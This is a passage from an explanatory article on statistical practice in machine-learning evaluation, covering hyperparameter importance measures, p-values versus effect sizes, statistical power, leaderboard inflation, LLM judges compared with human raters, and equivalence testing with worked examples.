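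Another difficulty is that some hyperparameters exist only for certain values of others. Suppose a search chooses between a neural network and a tree-based model, and only the neural network has a number of layers. Neural networks make up half of the best 10 per cent of configurations and nine tenths of the best 1 per cent, but their layer counts are distributed identically in the two groups. The choice of model has a D of 0.64, as before. If the analyst treats "no layers" as one more value, the number of layers also has a D of 0.64, even though changing it makes no difference, because "no layers" is rarer in the best 1 per cent.

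Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026) prove in *Conditional PED-ANOVA* that this leak is systematic. A dependent hyperparameter's variance is always at least as large as that of the hyperparameter it depends on. To fix this, they split the variance into a part between model types and a part within them, and count only the part within toward the dependent hyperparameter's importance. In the example, this gives the number of layers an importance of zero. They report that Optuna's default importance analysis leaves out hyperparameters that are missing from some runs or whose range changes. A hyperparameter's absence from the resulting chart is therefore not evidence that it is unimportant.

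### Three methods and three rankings

Different methods can rank the same settings very differently. In *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, Hostetter and Chi (2025) trained networks that encode if–then rules to play seven scenarios from the video game *Doom*. They analysed twelve design choices with functional ANOVA, PED-ANOVA and mean decrease in impurity, which measures a setting's importance by how much a forest's prediction error falls when its trees split on that setting. The table shows four of the choices in the simplest scenario, firing a pistol at a stationary monster.

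| Design choice | Functional ANOVA | Mean decrease in impurity | PED-ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sample rules at random | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Constraint on the sampling | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Number of rules | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| How well the rules must cover each input | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when methods give nearly the same values, was below 0.3 in five of the seven scenarios and 0.83 and 0.64 in the other two. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on the order of the settings, was between 0.53 and 0.75, where identical rankings would score 1 and three unrelated rankings would average 0.33. This agreement was significant in only three scenarios. Hostetter and Chi concluded that no reliable consensus was possible and used PED-ANOVA because they wanted to know what drives the best performance.

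Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since functional ANOVA covers the whole space and PED-ANOVA covers only the best part of it. It may also have arisen because the search program concentrated on promising settings, which left the forest with less information about the others, and because some choices, including the constraint, had an effect only when random sampling was on. A setting can account for a large share of the variation and still need no tuning. Functional ANOVA attributed between 0.30 and 0.49 of the variance to the constraint in every scenario, but Hostetter and Chi found that it should stay off.

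### The same hyperparameters across many datasets

An importance ranking from one search describes one dataset. In *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, van Rijn and Hutter (2018) applied functional ANOVA separately to 100 datasets, using 250,195 runs of three kinds of classifier, with at least 150 runs per dataset. For each kind of classifier, the same few hyperparameters were the most important on most datasets. For support vector machines, the most important was gamma, which controls how far the influence of each training example reaches, followed by the penalty for training errors. For random forests, the top two were the minimum number of examples in a tree's final branches and the number of features the tree considers at each split. For Adaboost, which combines many small trees, the top two were the depth of the trees and the learning rate.

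Van Rijn and Hutter then checked the rankings by a method that doesn't split variance. They ran a random search over all the hyperparameters except one, which they held at a fixed value, and repeated this for ten values spread across its range. If the average result was poor, the fixed hyperparameter was important. They averaged over ten values because, in preliminary experiments, fixing an important hyperparameter at a good default had made it look unimportant. The results agreed with those of functional ANOVA.

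That choice limits the check, because both methods measure how much a badly set hyperparameter hurts performance. Their agreement doesn't show that tuning it would beat a sensible default. Van Rijn and Hutter acknowledge that functional ANOVA will rate a hyperparameter as important even when the same value is best nearly everywhere. In their results for random forests, the minimum number of examples in a final branch was one of the two most important settings, but small values were usually best and the default was already good.

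The range searched matters here too. The number of trees had little effect on Adaboost, probably because even the lowest value searched, 50, was enough. *To tune or not to tune?* (Bahmani, El Shawi and colleagues, 2021) extended the study to 200 datasets and six classifiers, with 500 combinations of settings for each classifier on each dataset, and found the same leading hyperparameters for random forests and Adaboost. Both studies took their ranges from Auto-sklearn, so their agreement doesn't show that the rankings would hold over other ranges.

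### The gain from tuning

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, measure importance as the improvement that tuning brings over a good default. The tunability of one hyperparameter is

score with that hyperparameter at its best value − score with every hyperparameter at its default,

where all the others stay at their defaults in both terms. Probst and colleagues define the default as the combination with the best average result over many datasets, which they estimated from 500,000 runs of each of six algorithms on 38 datasets.

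In the constructed grid, suppose the default is the small model at the low learning rate, which has an accuracy of 90. Tuning only the learning rate gains 1 point, tuning only model size gains 2, and tuning both gains 3. Including the failed learning rate doesn't change these gains, because nobody would choose it. The gains are in points, so a team can compare them directly with its margin. If the default were the large model at the middle rate, all the gains would be zero, but the variance shares would not change. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) notes that tunability can be used directly to decide whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning.

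Probst and colleagues also suggest finding the best value of a hyperparameter on each dataset and searching only between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those values. This would normally exclude a learning rate that fails on every dataset.

Unlike variance shares, tunability has the weakness of depending on the single best score. If ten values of a hyperparameter are equally good and each gets one run, with noise that has a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above their true average. A hyperparameter with no effect would then appear worth tuning, and more so if more values were tried. A fitted model smooths out some of this noise, but the safest check is to rerun the default and the value that scored best several times with new seeds.

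### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

When hyperparameters interact, their separate gains don't add up to the joint gain. Suppose a model scores 90 with default settings and 92 after tuning the learning rate, momentum (how much each training step carries over from earlier ones), or both. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives each hyperparameter its average contribution over all possible tuning orders. In this example, the first one tuned adds two points and the second adds nothing, so each gets one point, and the two values add up to the total gain of two. A separate interaction term of −2 shows that the two gains overlap completely.

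*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to several payoffs, including tunability. In tuning a language model, they found nearly the situation just described. Their explanation of one optimised configuration attributed most of its improvement over the default to the learning rate. But the tunability analysis gave the learning rate and momentum equal importance with a negative interaction, so tuning momentum instead would have achieved a similar gain.

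They also show how the number of values affects a variance-based measure. Two hyperparameters each add one point at their best value and nothing otherwise. The first has two values and the second has m + 1, so their variances are 1/4 and m / (m + 1)². With ten values, the second has a variance of 0.09, about a third of the first's, although both have a tunability of one point.

Wever and colleagues tested the measures by searching over only the two hyperparameters that each one ranked highest. The pair chosen by tunability did better than the pair chosen by functional ANOVA. This result is useful to a team with a small budget, though the test somewhat favours tunability because it measures the improvement that tunability is designed to predict. The method also takes a lot of computation, because ten hyperparameters have 1,024 subsets and each subset needs its own search. Wever and colleagues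 therefore suggest running those searches on a fitted model instead of on real training runs. Errors in the fitted model then affect the importances, as they do in functional ANOVA.

Garouani and Barhrhouj use Shapley values before a search begins. They collected over nine million results from 14 classifiers on 164 datasets. For a new dataset, their method finds similar datasets in the collection, fits a model to their results, and calculates Shapley values for the predicted accuracy. The signs of these values show which ranges of a hyperparameter raise accuracy and which lower it. The search then covers only the two or three most influential hyperparameters, within their promising ranges.

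On six datasets, with searches limited to 30 runs, the guided search usually found good settings sooner than an ordinary search. On one dataset it exceeded 97 per cent accuracy at the first attempt, while the ordinary search needed about 12 attempts. On a 392-example dataset about cars, the guided search led early, but the ordinary search overtook it at about the 24th run. Garouani and Barhrhouj suggest that the collection may not have contained a similar enough dataset. They don't report repeating the searches with new seeds, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

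## Reading significance and size together

The prompt team now has a p-value and several measures of size for each factor, and these can seem to contradict one another. The templates had a p-value of 0.26, which is far from significant, but a partial eta squared of 0.20, which is large on Cohen's scale. To interpret the two together, the team has to know how many runs they were computed from, as the two-prompt example showed.

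### The same gap with more runs

Suppose the team repeated the grid with 30 runs per cell instead of 3 and got the same cell averages and residual variance. Each template average would now cover 60 runs, so the sum of squares for templates would be 60 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 30 instead of 3. Dividing by 2 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 15. The residual mean square is still 1, so F is also 15.

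| Runs per cell | F for templates | p | Eta squared | Widest gap between templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.022 | 1 point |
| 6 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.022 | 1 point |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 1 point |
| 30 | 15 | 0.000001 | 0.021 | 1 point |

As the number of runs per cell increases, the p-value falls from about one in four to about one in a million, while the gap stays at one point and eta squared stays near 0.02. The result first becomes significant at seven runs per cell (p = 0.041), although the templates have not changed.

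The extra runs are still useful. With three runs per cell, the 95 per cent interval for template 2's lead over template 1 was −0.3 to 2.3 points. With 30 it is 0.6 to 1.4, so the team knows that the lead is real but below the two-point margin. The p-value alone shows only that the lead is real. The average still doesn't show the interaction. With five examples, template 2 beats template 3 by two points, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.5, so even after 180 runs the team can't be sure whether that gap exceeds the margin.

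In the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, Wasserstein and Lazar point out that identical estimated effects have different p-values when their precision differs, and that a large effect can have an unimpressive p-value in a small or noisy experiment. They also write that crossing a threshold does not make a conclusion true or false, and that a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence by itself. They left out statistical power to keep the statement simple, though some contributors disagreed with that choice.

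A 2019 editorial in one of the American Statistical Association's journals recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". The association's president then convened a task force, which disagreed. Its *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* says that p-values "should not be abandoned" but do not necessarily measure practical significance. It also recommends that anyone who needs a threshold base it on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. The task force was writing about thresholds for p, but a margin in points follows this advice more directly.

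Researchers who compare classifiers have often reported only the p-value. Neumann, Plastino and colleagues, in *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, surveyed all 69 articles that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2017. Nine of them used both a classification method and a significance test, and none of the nine reported an effect size or the power of the test.

Language models make large samples easy to collect, so significance is easier to reach. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calculates that, for a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, power rises from 0.52 with 100 responses to more than 0.999 with 1,000. It presents this as a practical advantage over studies of people. But by the same formula, 100,000 responses would give 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.009 standard deviations, which is too small to matter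 for all but a few decisions.

With enough items, a test will also detect bias in the judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters, probably because a judge with little random error gives narrow intervals, so even a slight preference for one system's style becomes significant. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a subset of the items to estimate the judge's bias and correct the comparison for it. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

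### What a small experiment can miss

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test would find significant with a chosen probability, called its power, which is usually 80 per cent. For large samples, it is 2.8 standard errors (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*). An estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80 per cent of estimates to pass the threshold.

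With three runs per cell, the standard error of the gap between two templates is 0.58 points. Because the noise estimate has only 12 degrees of freedom, the minimum detectable gap rises from 2.8 to about 3.05 standard errors, or about 1.8 points. The table gives the same calculation for larger grids, using an ordinary test on one pair of templates chosen in advance.

| Runs per cell | Gap detected four times in five | Chance of detecting a true one-point gap |
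|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 points | 36 per cent |
| 6 | 1.2 points | 66 per cent |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 87 per cent |
| 30 | 0.5 points | Above 99 per cent |

If two templates truly differed by 1.8 points, a team with three runs per cell would get a non-significant result one time in five. So even when the small grid gives a non-significant result, the templates could differ by nearly the two-point margin.

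Published experiments are often too small to detect effects reliably. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculates that asking each question five times gives only 15 to 23 per cent power to detect a large effect within one combination of model and question. Reaching 80 per cent power takes 15 to 25 repeats. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained each version of its system with three seeds and compared the versions in pairs. The smallest gap it could detect with 80 per cent power ranged from 8 to 36 points, depending on how much the pairs varied. Treating the 384 test outcomes from the three seeds as independent would have given 7 points, which the paper describes as optimistic because it ignores variation between seeds.

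Noise can also be large for one measure and negligible for another in the same experiment. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek model with three seeds, the variation in accuracy invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. Three seeds were too few to compare accuracy but gave consistent results for the language and length of the reasoning.

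An experimenter can lower the minimum detectable difference by sampling more responses to each question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from a 2024 paper by Miller in which this cut the minimum from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent. Extra responses stop helping once most of the noise comes from the choice of questions, as the section on mixed models showed.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift between language models, shows how to report a null result. Adding a step to resolve ambiguities changed the main score by 0.009, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The paper estimates that its 172 cases could detect only a change of about 0.033 or more. This estimate is sound because it depends on the standard error, not on the observed effect. The paper also estimates that detecting a change of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases,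 and concludes that the step may have no effect or one too small for the study to detect.

### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

Low power also means that significant results tend to overestimate the true gap. In the opening experiment, with three runs per prompt, suppose that B's true advantage is one point. The test would detect it only about 16 per cent of the time. If the estimated noise is close to its true value of one point, the observed gap must exceed about 2.3 points to be significant, so the experiments that pass are mostly those that overestimate the gap. Allowing for chance variation in the noise estimate, the significant results in B's favour would show an average gap of about two points. That is twice the true gap and equal to the team's margin, so a team that acts only on significant results could easily adopt a prompt it should reject.

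Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) simulated this filter in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, with a true effect of half a standard deviation and about 500,000 significant results at each level of power. The last column covers only results in the correct direction.

| Power | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true effect | Significant estimates within 25 per cent of the truth |
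|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.86 | 0.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2.12 | 0.6 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 1.55 | 18 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.41 | 37 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1.13 | 65 per cent |

At 10 per cent power, 5.5 per cent of the significant results also had the wrong sign, compared with 0.5 per cent at 20 per cent power.

When power is low, significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect, so reaching significance despite low power does not make a result especially strong. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* discusses the mistaken belief that it does, which Loken and Gelman called the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy. Correcting for many tests worsens the exaggeration, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out, because only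 the largest estimates pass a stricter threshold.

Gelman and Carlin show that a sample of thousands can be too small to estimate a small effect reliably. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56 per cent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48 per cent for other parents (p = 0.015). The standard error of the difference was 3.3 points, and known influences on the sex ratio at birth usually shift it by about a point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant estimate would be eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19 per cent of the time.

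These calculations need a guess at the true effect from outside the study, and experts can disagree about it. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, criticises them on other grounds. Gelman and Carlin's 2014 article recommended the method both before and after data collection, but Gelman has since written that he sees its value as mainly rhetorical and would not use it in practice. Jaksic and colleagues also found that Gelman and Carlin's exaggeration ratio overstates the effect of filtering for significance when power is very low. The ratio averages absolute values, so it can exceed 1 even when nobody discards the non-significant results. The figures in the table avoid this problem. A team can heed the warning without calculating any ratio, by planning for adequate power and reporting every comparison it runs.

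Ranking exaggerates scores in the same way, even if nobody runs a test. A model at the top of a leaderboard is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have been lucky with the questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this luck by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. The model that wins a sample usually scores higher there than on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and scale it down to the full number of tasks:

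inflation = √(m / N) × average (winner's score in the sample − same model's score on all tasks),

where N is the number of tasks and m is the smaller number in each sample.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues estimate that this top score is inflated by 0.9 points. Each of the two came first in only about 30 per cent of the samples, and the model in third place came first in 26 per cent. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The theory behind the method assumes groups of exactly equal models, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation, so they also chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

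### How 240 judge designs compared with human raters

Vaugrante and Hagendorff report significance and size for the same designs, so their study shows how far the two can diverge. They had ten language models rate sentences for sentiment, and separately for toxicity, using four numerical scales and three levels of prompt detail, which gave 120 designs for each task. After converting all scores to a scale from 1 to 7, they compared each design's ratings with the average human rating of each sentence, taken from 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

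| Difference from human raters | Share of the 240 designs |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant | 67 per cent |
| Medium or large effect | 24 per cent |
| Average more than 0.2 points off | 16 per cent |
| Average more than 0.3 points off | 7 per cent |

A rough calculation supports Vaugrante and Hagendorff's decision not to treat significance as a guide to size. The judges' ratings of individual sentences were off by about half a point on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 500 sentences, the standard error of a judge's average signed error is then 0.6 / √500 = 0.027, so an average signed error of about 0.05 points is enough for significance. With 50 sentences it would take about 0.17 points, and far fewer designs would have differed significantly from people, even though the judges were no more accurate.

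The "medium or large" label also needs care, because the effect size here, the rank-biserial correlation, measures how consistently a judge errs in one direction. It is computed by ranking the sentences by the size of the gap between judge and humans, subtracting the sum of the ranks where the judge scored lower from the sum where it scored higher, and dividing by the sum of all ranks. A judge that rated every sentence 0.05 points too high would therefore get the maximum value of 1. The last two rows of the table are more useful to a team that cares about the size of the error in points.

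Most of the larger errors came from the toxicity task, where 32 per cent of the designs were more than 0.2 points off, compared with 1 per cent for sentiment. The scale from −3 to 3 was the worst, with an average error of 0.31 points on toxicity, possibly because judges read its zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without that scale, the average error for toxicity fell from 0.16 to 0.11 points.

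These results support Vaugrante and Hagendorff's conclusion that most judges are reliable on average, but their other results show that two judges with a small average difference aren't necessarily interchangeable. When marking answers right or wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 was 96.3 per cent accurate and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4 per cent. But 79 per cent of Claude's errors were wrong answers that it accepted, compared with 44 per cent of DeepSeek's. Across all ten models, this share ranged from 41 to 97 per cent. In 3,600 verdicts each, Claude accepted about 105 wrong answers and DeepSeek about 57.

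The ranking of the models also depended on the design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten models by agreement with people under each of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale. Five models came first at least once on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four toxicity designs and ninth in two others. Some of this reshuffling could be sampling noise, because the models' average errors per sentence on sentiment ranged only from 0.34 to 0.41 points. Either way, comparing judges under a single prompt and scale gives weak evidence about which one is best.

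Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show how such hidden differences can affect later research. They simulated 10,000 patients taking either a new drug or an older one, and set the new drug's true effect on side effects at 1.0 in log-odds. Three imaginary annotators then read the patients' records.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Errors | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
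| 1 | 85.0 per cent | Random | 0.62 |
| 2 | 93.6 per cent | Mostly missed side effects of the new drug | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93.8 per cent | Mostly missed side effects of the older drug | 1.43 |

Annotators 2 and 3 differ by only 0.2 points of accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Annotator 1 makes more mistakes than either but gives the least biased estimate.

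Yang and Wang also had eight real language models score pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's benefit was significant with all eight models' scores, but a reader who looked only at significance would miss that the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 with the original human scores.

### When a small difference matters

Small differences matter most when models are closely ranked. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, so a design choice worth one point could decide which model leads. But 7 of the 13 rises were smaller than the inflation that Xu and colleagues estimated, and they put 13 models in the leading group. A one-point effect matters a great deal to a company that wants to announce first place, but a buyer choosing among those 13 models would do better to treat them as tied and decide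 on price or speed.

Small differences can also add up. Three changes worth 0.8 points each would all fall below the prompt team's margin, but together they could gain 2.4 points, which the team would lose by rejecting them one by one. Improvements can overlap, as they did in the search systems, so the team should test the combination directly. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings, changing a single design choice moved a judge's average by 0.15 to 0.19 points, while two designs picked at random differed by 0.22. Combining choices therefore added little on average, but the two most different designs were 1.08 points apart.

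Small effects matter most clearly when the event is rare and harmful. Suppose one prompt leads a medical assistant to give a dangerous answer twice in every 1,000 questions, and another does so once. The second prompt raises the share of safe answers by only 0.1 percentage points, and the choice of prompt accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the variance in whether an answer is safe. Over a million questions, it still prevents about 1,000 dangerous answers. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent power takes about 23,500 questions per prompt, so an ordinary evaluation would almost certainly miss it. When failures are this rare, a non-significant result on a few hundred questions is almost no evidence that the prompts are equally safe.

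The benefit also has to outweigh the drawbacks. Neumann and colleagues describe a trial of aspirin for preventing heart attacks, with more than 22,000 participants and a p-value below 0.00001. Doctors recommended aspirin because of this result, but the effect size proved extremely small, and many people took on the risk of side effects for no benefit. Neumann and colleagues use the case to argue that researchers should report effect sizes. But heart attacks are rare over a few years, so a standardised effect size would be small even if the drug prevented a good share of them. A patient needs to know how many heart attacks the drug prevents per thousand people and how many people it harms.

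Evaluators can safely ignore a difference when no plausible use of the score depends on it. For the prompt team, a one-point gain doesn't justify retesting the software around a new template. If the software already supported all three templates and they cost the same to run, the margin would be close to zero. The team could take the highest-scoring template whatever the p-value, since choosing wrongly between two nearly equal prompts would do almost no harm.

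## Showing that a difference is negligible

In the prompt team's 18 runs, template 2 scored one point higher than template 1 on average. That is inside the two-point margin, but the true difference could be outside it. Unlike an ordinary test, which starts by assuming no difference, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data must provide evidence that it is smaller. A small experiment therefore tends to end in "not shown to be negligible" instead of "no difference found".

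### Where the margin comes from

The margin depends on the practical consequences of a difference, so it can't be calculated from the scores alone. The cost of switching is often the simplest basis. Suppose a team's service answers 600,000 questions a year, each wrong answer costs about 10 cents in customer support, and retesting the software around a new template costs $1,200. One point of accuracy prevents 6,000 wrong answers and saves $600 a year, so a new template must gain at least two points to pay for itself within a year, and the margin is two points. If the service answered ten times as many questions, the margin would be 0.2 points, and showing that two equally good templates differ by less than that would take about a hundred times as many runs.

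Knopov and Shvai (2026) base a margin on a similar judgement in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. They re-examine a comparison of two ways to train an image classifier that can also flag images unlike those it learned from. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newer training method is harder to implement and tune, and the original researchers judged that a gain of less than 0.01 would not justify adopting it. The margin applies in both directions because a deficit of more than 0.01 would rule out the new method as a replacement. The original researchers chose this margin while analysing the data, so Knopov and Shvai treat the case as an illustration of equivalence testing.

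Lakens allows researchers who have no better basis for choosing a margin to use the smallest difference their study could detect. Knopov and Shvai decline to do this, and a team with a decision to make should also avoid it, because the rule gives a smaller experiment a wider margin.

When the scores are human ratings, researchers can also base the margin on how much the raters disagree. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, tested language models that adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated how well two models met 30 requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small, specially trained model averaged 3.04 and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.92. Stylianou and colleagues set the margin at 0.25 points, which is stricter than the 0.44 given by a common rule of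 thumb, half the standard deviation of the ratings. The 90 per cent interval for the gap ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero but lies inside the margin, so the gap is probably real but negligible by this standard.

This basis is weaker than a cost because the spread of ratings shows how far a single rating can stray, not how large an average gap listeners would care about. The verdict was also close. The analysis allows for some listeners being harsher than others, but not for listeners differing in which model they prefer. If that variation had raised the standard error from 0.069 to 0.083, the interval would have crossed the margin.

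### Margins taken from the data

An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always pass the test by picking a margin just wide enough to contain the interval. For templates 1 and 2, that margin is 2.03 points with three runs per cell and 1.30 points with 30. The data rule out gaps larger than these, but they don't show that gaps up to that size are small enough to ignore.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when a team replaces a judge model with its next version. Old and new versions of three judge models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the new Gemma judge was stricter by about the same amount. To test whether the versions differed only in what they knew, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of these two judges the same list of neutral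 facts about each proposal. Across 128 comparisons, the facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a change of 0.143 or more. Because they had not fixed a margin in advance, Zhang and Yang call such figures "exclusion bounds" rather than declarations of equivalence.

The caution is justified here because a change just under the bound would have closed about half of the gap between versions on these proposals, which was 0.32 for Qwen and 0.26 for Gemma. Few people would call that negligible. The experiment shows that neutral facts don't remove the gap, but it leaves open whether they reduce it by a useful amount.

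Another of their bounds is too wide to support any conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, notes describing a proposal's defects closed 0.214 standard deviations more of the gap than mismatched notes did. A planned replication with the third family of judges, Mistral, found a difference of −0.082. This does not establish a null result, because the replication's exclusion bound is 0.427, twice the original effect. Zhang and Yang accept that a bound this wide makes a result inconclusive.

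### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST. For an observed gap d, a standard error SE and a margin δ, the analyst calculates

t₁ = (d + δ) / SE and t₂ = (d − δ) / SE.

The first statistic tests whether the true gap could be −δ or lower, and a large positive value is evidence against that. The second tests whether the true gap could be δ or higher, and a large negative value is evidence against that. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the analyst concludes that the true gap lies between −δ and δ. The analyst doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the true gap can't be below −δ and above δ at once, so at most one rejection can be a mistake.

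For templates 1 and 2, d is 1, SE is 0.58 and δ is 2. The first statistic is 3 / 0.58 = 5.2, which easily rules out template 2 being two points worse. The second is −1 / 0.58 = −1.73, which has a p-value of 0.054 with 12 degrees of freedom, so the team narrowly failed to show that template 2's lead is less than two points.

Both one-sided tests reject at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 per cent in one tail.

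| Runs per cell | Standard error | 90 per cent interval | Larger p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.03 to 2.03 | 0.054 | Undecided |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.70 to 1.30 | Below 0.0001 | Different but negligible |

With three runs per cell, the interval contains both zero and the margin, but with 30 runs and the same averages and noise, it contains neither. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval next to the margin, so that a reader with a different margin can see whether the conclusion would change.

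A team that cares about only one direction needs only one of the tests. For example, a team already using template 1 may only need to know whether template 2 improves results enough to replace it, and can run the second test alone.

### How many runs an equivalence test needs

Showing that a difference is negligible takes planning, because with too few runs the interval can be wider than the margin whatever the scores turn out to be. Knopov and Shvai give the number of runs needed for each of two methods when the methods are truly equal:

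n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score, and z₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 0.05 level. For 80 per cent power, z₂ is 1.28, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 10 per cent of the time. We use 10 per cent because the test can fail if the estimate strays too far in either direction, so the permitted 20 per cent of failures is split equally between the two sides.

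With one point of noise and a two-point margin, n is 4.3 runs per template. Allowing for the uncertainty in a noise estimate from so few runs raises this to six, the number the grid provides. But that assumes the templates are equal. If template 2 really leads by one point, the true gap is only one point from the margin instead of two, and the grid has only about a 48 per cent chance of showing that the gap is negligible. Reaching 80 per cent takes about 13 runs per template, or seven per cell.

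The comparison of the two training methods lacked this planning and had only two runs per method. The average AUROCs were 0.702 and 0.708, a gap of 0.0056, and the 90 per cent interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to 0.01. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.008. With that much noise and so few runs, the interval would typically extend 0.023 on either side of the estimate, so even identical averages would not have been enough to show equivalence. When Knopov and Shvai simulated the experiment with this level of noise, it showed equivalence about 3 per cent of the time.

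Knopov and Shvai calculate that 80 per cent power at the 0.01 margin takes 12 runs per method if the methods are truly equal. If the true gap is the observed 0.0056, 12 runs give 36 per cent power, and reaching 80 per cent takes about 42. For equal methods, tightening the margin to 0.005 raises the requirement to 45 runs, and widening it to 0.02 lowers it to four. However, they advise never using fewer than five because the formula is unreliable below that. Testing on more images would have helped little, since the choice of images accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variance between runs.

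When every run uses the same test set, σ should be the observed standard deviation between runs, with no separate allowance for the sampling of questions. On the sentiment benchmark SST-2, all 25 retrained models answered the same 82 per cent of items correctly, so their accuracies varied much less than independent draws of questions would suggest. Adding the allowance would have raised the number of runs needed for a one-point margin from 5 to 20. Five runs support a claim only about that benchmark, not about new questions of the same kind.

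### The formula on real training runs

Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on two public collections of retrained models. One contains 1,000 copies of a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. The other, MultiBERTs, contains 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from scratch with its own seed and then fine-tuned for several tasks. The table gives the noise between runs and the number of runs per method needed to show that two equal methods differ by less than one point of accuracy.

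| Collection and task | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifying images | 1.36 | 33 |
| MultiBERTs, judging sentiment (SST-2) | 0.49 | 5 |
| MultiBERTs, whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 0.21 | 3 (5 advised) |
| MultiBERTs, the same kind of task on a 277-item test (RTE) | 6.09 | 636 |

With the same model and training recipe, as in the last three rows, a run count that is enough for one benchmark can still be too low for another. On RTE, even a five-point margin requires 27 runs per method.

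The 1,000 CIFAR-10 copies all share one recipe, so the true difference between any two groups of them is zero, and Knopov and Shvai could count how often the test correctly declared two groups equivalent. With 33 runs per group and a one-point margin, it did so 80 per cent of the time, as planned. Where the formula predicts at least 20 per cent power, its predictions were within 5 percentage points of the observed rate, even though the accuracies were far from normally distributed, with a tail of poorly trained copies.

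They also compared real pairs of methods. Two standard training algorithms, Adam and SGD, differed by 0.02 points across ten matched seeds, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.80 to 0.77, which is within a one-point margin. But when they repeated the test on every possible pair of seeds from those ten, only 4 per cent of the pairs showed equivalence, and with five seeds the figure was 7 per cent. A paper with two or three seeds per method would almost always have had to report this comparison as inconclusive.

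Changing the learning rate for fine-tuning BERT produced three different verdicts on three tasks.

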